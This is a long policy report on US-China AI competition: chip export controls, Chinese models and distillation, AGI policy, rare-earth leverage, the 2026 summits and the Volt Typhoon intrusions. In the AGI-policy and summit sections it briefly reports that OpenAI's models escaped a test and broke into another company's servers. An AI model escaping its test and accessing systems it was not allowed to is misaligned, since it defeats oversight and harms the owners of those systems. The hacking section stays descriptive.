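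At a Senate hearing two days later, both parties attacked how Nvidia and the government had handled the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds". These criticisms do not establish how many chips reached China.

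The government had already acted. On 16 November, as Trump left for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published a rule against both smuggling and renting. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. American companies that run data centres there are exempt.
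- Data centres outside the United States that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies with headquarters in China have 90 days to obtain a license or face restrictions on future chips.
- The license requirement does not cover systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

The last exemption could matter a good deal because Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are also large AI developers. Its effect will depend largely on how officials distinguish a shopping system from one that trains models.

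The rule also formally cancelled Biden's worldwide licensing scheme. Commerce had promised in early 2025 to replace that scheme but took until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the new rule to affect China far more than blacklisting a single company would.

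A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said that it would disrupt global supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The complaint about supply chains has some merit, since companies in the five countries must now wait for American licenses whether or not they deal with China. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised to retaliate if the United States enforced the rule.

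### State funds, domestic chips and efficient models

China was funding its own chip industry before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a third round worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes a further venture fund of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI, robotics and other new technologies.

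Huawei and Cambricon are the best-known Chinese designers of AI chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says their products can already handle many inference tasks. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about a tenth in the year to September 2026. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it does not show how many advanced AI chips SMIC can make. Another expert in the article says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck.

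Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so most of its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) are unused at any moment. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and that the final run cost about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The H800s were American chips that the first version of the controls had allowed, so V3 is not evidence that China could do without Nvidia.

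Later Chinese models are larger but follow the same approach. Zhou (2026) gives the sizes of three of them in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly, "From technological change to global governance").

| Model and developer | Total parameters | Parameters active at once | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
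| GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI | 743 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |

All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. According to Zhou, using them costs a fraction of the price of comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth. Open weights also suit companies that are short of chips, because users can supply the hardware. Developers have adapted DeepSeek V4 Pro to run on Huawei's chips, so the model can help create demand for those chips.

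### The distillation dispute

American officials offer a less flattering explanation of China's progress. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which can transfer abilities that were originally expensive to develop.

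Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that Chinese officials, in talks with the Americans in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official said the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

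If the American official is right, chip controls alone will not keep China far behind, because its companies can get some of the benefit of American chips by querying American models and training on the answers. Test scores would also overstate China's ability to advance by itself, because a company that learns mainly from a rival's answers can catch up quickly but will find it harder to overtake. The public evidence does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation, and the two governments have obvious reasons to disagree about it.

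### What Chinese policy says about AGI

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI+ Initiative in August 2025. It calls for AI in six areas, including science, industry, consumption and government. The headline targets are for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 (Shanghai government, *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst*, 2025). The plan also promotes open-source AI, according to a translation of the document (State Council, 2025), and does not set AGI as a goal.

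China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030 and includes an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (translation from *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*). The instruction takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, but Trivium China considers the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI (*15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda*, 2026).

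The translation is uncertain because the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a weaker idea than AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points this out, and interprets "exploring pathways" as a cautious phrase that implies no near-term deadline. One commenter on the translated passage says that Chinese AI plans have used the term since 2017. If so, its appearance in the Five-Year Plan shows a rise in status more than a new idea.

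Commentators also disagree about the tone of the rest. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasizes a promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Both may be accurate, since a government can be ambitious about technology in general without believing that AGI is close.

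In November 2026, official writing on the dangers of AI became more alarming. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan. Qing (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The essay also criticizes "certain countries" for repeated export controls, which it says make cooperation on military AI and risk assessment harder.

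Chinese officials had already warned about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects earlier statements, including one that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". In July, Qiushi's website carried a commentary by Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), about an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Zhong blamed the American preference for letting the market lead.

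Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the November essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view but adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion and not a change in policy. The essay does not call for slower development. A Qiushi follow-up on 27 November recommended keeping AI under human control while leaving industry room to innovate.

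### Whether China is racing

People who believe China is racing can cite its companies' statements as well as the country's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's aim is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would be a step towards AI that improves itself.

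Chinese models are close behind American ones. In March 2026 Chinese developers had seven of the 28 best language models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Zhou reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July, placed fourth of 189 models in the same company's tests. Späth finds that open models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months. He regards the contest between China and the United States as a true race, in which leading at the frontier matters greatly.

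But a close second place does not prove there is a race to AGI, because a company that sells chatbots and coding tools would want a model almost as good as its rivals' even if it never expected to build AGI. Späth's argument is about what both countries stand to gain, and a government may see its interests differently.

One reason to doubt that China is racing is that its technology companies plan to spend less than American ones and are worth far less. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Stargate, a single American data-centre programme, has a planned budget of $500 billion. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* calculates that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 27 per cent of Nvidia's value. These comparisons exaggerate the difference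 somewhat, because construction is cheaper in China and the country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

China has also not concentrated its computing power on a single project. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, describe a state-backed computing network and a programme to move data processing from the crowded east to the west. These projects spread capacity across regions and users. A government trying to reach AGI quickly would more likely give most of its best chips to one or two laboratories.

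Beijing's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence, because it meant forgoing computing power that Chinese companies were short of. Some 600,000 powerful chips were sitting in Hong Kong, and the government chose to hold most of them back to protect its own industry. That choice makes little sense if Beijing expects AGI to decide the contest within two or three years, and more sense if it expects to compete for decades and worries that Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

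China has put most of its official effort into everyday use of AI, though it's not clearly ahead there either. CSIS compares conflicting surveys. In one, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. In another, 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. China's lead is much clearer in factories, where it had about two million robots in 2024, five times the American total.

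On this evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, while their government is mainly trying to spread AI and to stop depending on foreign chips. This difference could shrink quickly. The state has great power over its companies, and officials who read about an intelligence explosion in Qiushi might conclude that China should reach AGI first. The chip controls could lead them to the same conclusion.

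### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls have probably slowed the training of China's best models. Chinese companies would not rent chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones if domestic chips worked equally well. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tao cites a report by the American broadcaster CNBC that tighter controls and limits on distillation could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. An industry expert quoted in Tao's article accepts that the gap "could persist for quite some time", even though the newspaper that published it usually promotes Chinese progress.

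The gap between American and Chinese AI has remained small so far because chip controls work slowly. Chinese companies had stocks of older chips, the early rules had loopholes, and better methods made up for some of the missing hardware. But those methods give China no lasting advantage, since American developers can copy them and use them with far more chips.

The controls have also encouraged self-reliance, particularly in inference. Tao quotes an analyst who expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to Chinese chips. Companies that once preferred Nvidia now have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei, and each company that does so makes Huawei's products more useful to others. But DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades. The controls made this existing policy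 more urgent and helped create a market for its products.

Huang and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from this. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Amodei says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Each man's company stands to gain from the policy he recommends. Beijing's limits on the H200 weaken Huang's case, because they protect Huawei even when Washington allows sales. He could reply that Beijing would be less determined to protect Huawei if the United States had never shown it might cut off supply.

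Controls on chipmaking equipment are better justified than controls on chips alone. If China cannot buy Nvidia's chips but can make good substitutes, the restriction mainly costs Nvidia sales. Without the best lithography machines, China will struggle to make enough substitutes for large-scale training. But each new restriction gives China more reason to try to build those machines itself, and the American advantage would shrink if it succeeded.

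American chip controls also give China a reason to look for choke points of its own. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher controls lead a cornered China to seek leverage elsewhere, perhaps even over Taiwan. So far, China's most effective leverage has been rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons.

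## China's rare-earth controls and the 2026 talks on AI

In April 2025 China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare-earth metals and of magnets that contain them. Within two months, the resulting parts shortages had stopped work at car factories in the United States and Japan, without any cyberattack or sabotage. The shortages gave Beijing leverage over American tariffs and technology controls. The two countries agreed to a trade truce in the autumn, and in 2026 Trump and Xi met three times to maintain it and discuss other matters, including AI.

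### What rare earths do and why China refines them

The rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Manufacturers combine one of them, neodymium, with iron and boron to make the strongest permanent magnets on sale. These magnets make motors small and light for their power. Most electric cars have them in the drive motor, and petrol cars have them in the power steering, pumps and seats. Wind turbines, hard drives and guided missiles use them too. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium, two other rare earths, keeps a magnet from losing its strength in the heat of an engine. Another, yttrium, goes into coatings that protect jet engine blades.

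Rare-earth metals are fairly common in the ground, but they are hard to separate because they occur mixed together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and runs the solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent. Each tank makes the solution slightly richer in one element. The process leaves toxic waste, some of it radioactive.

The United States led the world in rare earths until the 1980s, thanks to the Mountain Pass mine in California. Chinese producers then undercut the mine with state support, cheap labour and looser environmental rules, and refineries elsewhere closed. By 2024 China had 91 per cent of the world's refining capacity, according to an S&P Global figure in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China's share of mining is smaller, but mines elsewhere do little to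 reduce dependence on China if their ore has to be refined there. Until April 2025, Mountain Pass sold much of its output to China.

### The April 2025 licenses and the car plants

Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licenses for seven of the less common rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) describes the controls as retaliation for the tariffs. Neodymium was not on the list, but the rules still covered the heat-resistant neodymium magnets in cars, because these usually contain dysprosium or terbium.

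The rules still allowed exports, but an exporter had to apply for a license and say who would use the goods. The ministry had 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide, while many car makers and their suppliers held only a few weeks' stock. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

Ford stopped making the Explorer at its Chicago Assembly Plant for a week that month. Suzuki stopped most production of the Swift at its Sagara plant in Japan on 26 May, then restarted partially on 13 June and fully on 16 June. Suzuki cited only a shortage of parts, which press reports attributed to the Chinese rules. CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, said in early June that several production lines in Europe had also shut down. Its members had filed hundreds of license applications since April, and China had granted about a quarter of them.

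The losses in Japan and the European Union were spillover from a dispute over American tariffs. China could hardly have spared them, because if it had controlled exports only to the United States, a trader could have bought magnets in Germany and shipped them to American buyers.

Licensing also gave Beijing some deniability, even though the rules were public. A ministry that wants to apply pressure can process applications slowly and ask for more documents, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the delay is deliberate or the office is overwhelmed. By June the ministry had both a reason to go slowly and far more applications than usual.

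### The October 2025 rules and the truce

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader export controls on rare earths. They added five elements, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths. From 1 December, a foreign company would need a Chinese license to export certain products made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or one dollar in a $1,000 component. The rules also covered certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American equipment.

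Two clauses concerned the AI rivalry directly. China would decide case by case whether to license the use of its rare earths in making more advanced processors and memory chips, or the equipment to produce them, and in research on AI with potential military uses. It would normally refuse licenses to foreign armed forces. Under these rules, a Dutch company that put Chinese rare earths into a chipmaking machine might have needed permission from Beijing as well as from The Hague and Washington.

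Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and new controls on software. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce.

| What China gave | What the United States gave |
|---|---|
| It suspended the October rare-earth rules for a year. | It suspended for a year a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. |
| It promised to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. | It halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl. |
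| It agreed to end retaliation against American chip companies. | It suspended new port fees on Chinese ships for a year. |

The soybean figure comes from Commersant's *china to buy 17 bil in us farm products per year*. The American blacklist rule was ten days old when China announced its October controls, so both governments were largely withdrawing threats they had made that autumn. China's main rule on foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect.

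The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) went further, claiming that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies* reports that China did agree to issue general licenses, which cover repeated shipments, for rare earths and some other minerals going to American users. But China kept the April 2025 controls, and more than a year later EconoTimes found that the seven heavy rare earths were still controlled.

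### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, which leaves countries less equally dependent on each other than people once hoped trade would make them. A state with legal authority over a hub, they argued, can use it against others by cutting them off, which they called the chokepoint effect, or by watching what passes through, which they called the panopticon effect. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorist financing, and later joined Europe in using it to cut off Iranian banks.

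Chinese refining is a hub of this kind, and the licenses had both effects. They delayed shipments, and they required foreign companies to tell the Chinese government who their customers were and what they made. Some companies complained that this information was commercially sensitive.

The theory also holds that a state can make only limited use of a hub without laws and officials to control it. In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Beijing denied ordering a halt. By 2025, Beijing had an export control law and a licensing office, and could decide which buyers received supplies and how quickly.

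China's rare-earth controls won it limited concessions from the United States. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth export licenses. In October China's threat of wider controls helped persuade the United States to suspend the blacklist rule, which it had introduced only weeks earlier.

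Beijing got much less on the main American chip controls. Washington has since allowed sales of the H200, but many American officials and companies wanted those sales for their own reasons. On 16 November 2026, with the truce still in force and a summit three days away, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. The United States also had leverage, because its tariffs were hurting Chinese exporters. Nobody can say exactly how much the rare-earth controls contributed to either side's concessions.

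### How long replacement would take

Buyers have started to look for suppliers outside China, and governments are paying much of the cost. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine. It also gave the company a ten-year guarantee of $110 a kilogram for its main product, about twice the market price at the time. Without such a guarantee, Chinese refiners could drive a new competitor out of business by cutting their prices.

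MP Materials plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028 and reach a total capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, so MP's factories could replace roughly a sixth of those exports. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, but its output is small compared with China's.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. The first grants from its fund will be worth between $1 million and $50 million each and will go towards a system for tracking and speeding up shipments. The system may help goods through customs, but it won't add refining capacity.

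A magnet factory takes two or three years to build, a refinery somewhat longer, and a new mine often more than ten. Japan is the best guide to how quickly a country can reduce its dependence on China, because it has been trying since 2010. It financed Lynas, built up stockpiles and redesigned products to use less of the metals. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over roughly a decade, but Japan still depends heavily on China for the heavier elements. The United States is spending more and started with a working mine, so it may move faster, but China will probably keep much of its leverage into the 2030s, particularly over dysprosium and terbium.

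Each use of China's leverage strengthens the case for new mines and refineries elsewhere, so China has a reason to use it sparingly. Suspending the controls can weaken that case, because private investors are less willing to pay for a refinery when Chinese metal is cheap and easy to get. The price guarantee to MP Materials partly protects that company, but most others have no such guarantee.

### Three summits in 2026

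Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he and Xi had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". It also said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's own statements did not mention a deal on rare earths.

Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), found only "minor inconsistencies" between the two governments' accounts. That may understate the problem with rare earths, because Washington will struggle to hold Beijing to a promise it never published. In September, 17 months after the controls began, the United States was still asking for shipments to "return to appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

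AI became a separate item in the trade talks in September, when Chinese and US officials held a dialogue on it just before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration.

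Expectations for the visit were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A day later the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

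People have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has said which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other. It is not publicly known, for example, whether the United States would have to tell China about an incident like the escape of OpenAI's models in July. The channel would also fail if one side refused to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

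The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific the next day. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent describes is broader because it would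 also cover conventional attacks.

The Chinese-language account of the meeting from Xinhua, the state news agency, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military AI. The account is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it.

### What the governments put in writing

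The commitments from these meetings differ a good deal in how firm they are.

| Commitment | Who announced it | How far it had got after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth rules | Both governments | In force, after a two-month extension, until 10 January 2027 |
| Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country | Both governments | Negotiators had not finished the deal |
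| Memorandum on preventing military crises | China's foreign ministry | The two sides had agreed in September to sign one |
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments | Officials had met once before the Washington summit and planned a second round for November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Neither had explained when it would use the channel |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, in an interview | No definition |
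| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | No published text |

The suspension is the firmest of these because China put it into its own regulations, which exporters can read and use. Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI from any of the three summits, although Trump and Xi did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. EconoTimes lists nuclear risk, oil and reform of the United Nations among the declaration's subjects, but not AI.

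Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries will also draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, which could turn some of these statements into obligations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce runs out.

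### Trump, Xi and global rules

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that he thought regulation could hamper innovation. These remarks are in tension with "minimum guardrails" but need not contradict them. Trump could accept a loose understanding with Xi that he can interpret or abandon as he likes, while refusing rules that an international body would write or enforce.

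Xi wants China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety, and the warnings in official Chinese journals suggest that some of the concern is sincere. But China would also gain from international rules that it helped to write. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. They also cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. A rule that slowed the largest training runs would therefore hurt American companies more than Chinese ones.

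Neither leader has offered to let the other inspect his country's AI projects. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He thought competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But the pressure to automate would remain. Each side will find it hard to tell whether the other has taken people out of the decision to fire a missile, because satellite images don't show whether a person or a program gave the order.

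### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

The United States and China have tried before to restrain a new technology through a promise between presidents. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline. They announced these commitments in parallel statements rather than a treaty.

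Chinese commercial hacking did decline. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that it was seeing far fewer successful break-ins by groups based in China. But the fall in its data had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American indictment in May 2014 of five Chinese military officers for hacking. In the weeks before the summit, the Obama administration had also signalled that it was preparing sanctions. The promise may have worked partly because Xi had other reasons to make it.

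The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was clearly breaking the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from restraint. Some of the earlier decline may also have been only apparent, because more careful hackers connected to the ministry took over work from military units.

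The AI commitments of 2026 look weaker than this agreement in two ways. The 2015 text specified fairly precisely what each government would not do, while nobody has defined "minimum guardrails". Victims of theft could also find intruders in their own networks and show their government the evidence, which is how the Americans knew that the promise was failing. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether a Chinese or American officer approved an attack that an AI system recommended. Some strategists would instead have each side deter the other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

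The incident channel could still be useful without any of this, because two governments that want to avoid a war have a reason to explain an accident. It would do less about deliberate acts. The 2015 agreement had a similar gap. It covered theft for commercial gain but left both countries free to spy on each other, and it did not stop China from pre-positioning in American electricity and water networks.

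## Chinese intrusions into American power and water networks

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group that has spent years breaking into American power, water, telecoms and transport networks. American officials believe the group is gaining access in advance so that China could disrupt these services in a crisis, most likely one over Taiwan. China denies any involvement. No public evidence shows that the group has cut off electricity or water, so the dispute is mainly about what it was preparing to do.

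### What investigators found

Microsoft disclosed the group on 24 May 2023, alongside a joint advisory from the United States and its four closest intelligence partners. Bamber and Shelley (2026) write in *Major Cyber Incident* that the campaign began in mid-2021 and had victims in Guam and on the American mainland. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific whose air and naval bases would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft had "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

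American agencies investigated break-ins at the victims' own sites and published their findings in February 2024 in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They confirmed that Volt Typhoon had entered several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater, and had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies now had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology.

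They gave two main reasons for ruling out ordinary spying. First, the targets included water utilities, which hold few secrets that a foreign government would want. Second, spies would normally have taken documents, but after stealing staff passwords these intruders did little except study the network and return over months or years to check that the passwords still worked.

The intruders also tried to get from office computers to the equipment that runs the service. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA and its partners warned that such access could let an attacker interfere with energy and water controls, or with the cooling of server rooms. Canada's cyber agency thought China was less likely to attack Canadian infrastructure directly, but it expected an attack on the United States to affect Canada too because the two countries' systems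 are connected.

### Why the intruders were hard to find

Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon rarely used malicious programs, which security software is good at spotting. It logged in with employees' passwords and used the administrative tools already on the computers, a practice specialists call "living off the land". Most of its activity looked like routine work by the utility's technicians, and it deleted some of the records that would have revealed the intrusion.

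The group also hid its location by taking over home and small-office routers, many of them too old to receive security updates, and sending its traffic through them. A connection controlled from China could then appear to come from an American household. AllSides' *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say* (2024) describes how the FBI and the Justice Department removed the group's software from hundreds of American routers in an operation announced that January.

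Volt Typhoon soon recovered. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, described a newer system that it calls Silent Train. The group links several hijacked devices into a chain, uses it to enter one target, and then discards the chain. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group can build a new chain in less than two minutes and that a session lasts about four hours on average. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the system was hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

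The short visits are consistent with access that lasts for years, because an intruder with a working password can stay away for months, return for an afternoon and leave almost nothing for the victim to notice. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims over three years, but it sees only part of the group's activity.

Other Chinese groups use hijacked devices in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that agencies in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere jointly warned about the practice in April. One network, Raptor Train, had infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide.

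### A small utility in Massachusetts

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies two towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. On a Friday shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, the FBI called its assistant general manager, David Ketchen, to say that hackers had probably got into its systems. FBI and CISA staff arrived the following Monday. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* is based on an account by Dragos, an operational technology security company that helped the utility recover.

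Dragos found that Volt Typhoon had been in the network since February. The intruders had moved from one system to another, looking for the operating procedures for the utility's equipment and the layout of its part of the grid. They did not get sensitive customer data. The utility removed them and redesigned its network to make what they had learned less useful.

Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* says they entered the operational technology network, while The Record describes only movement between systems and the theft of data about the equipment. Such data would help someone prepare an attack, but access to the controls might let them carry it out. The public cannot tell which account is right because the investigators could share very little detail, according to CPO Magazine.

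A blackout in two Massachusetts towns would hardly affect a war over Taiwan. The group may have chosen Littleton because it was easy to enter, or because it wanted to learn how American utilities work. CISA also found that some small victims provided services to larger organisations or important places. Small utilities are often poorly protected, and CSIS notes that federal security standards for electricity cover the high-voltage system but not local distribution. The FBI told Littleton about the break-in, which it might not have found on its own.

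### Preparing for sabotage, spying, or both

Later evidence has complicated the agencies' 2024 account. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that Volt Typhoon's victims also include defence contractors, satellite operators and universities that do military research, all of which a conventional spy would target. Black Lotus Labs saw the group take documents about military operations. Horka said of spying and pre-positioning, "I think it's a combination of the two."

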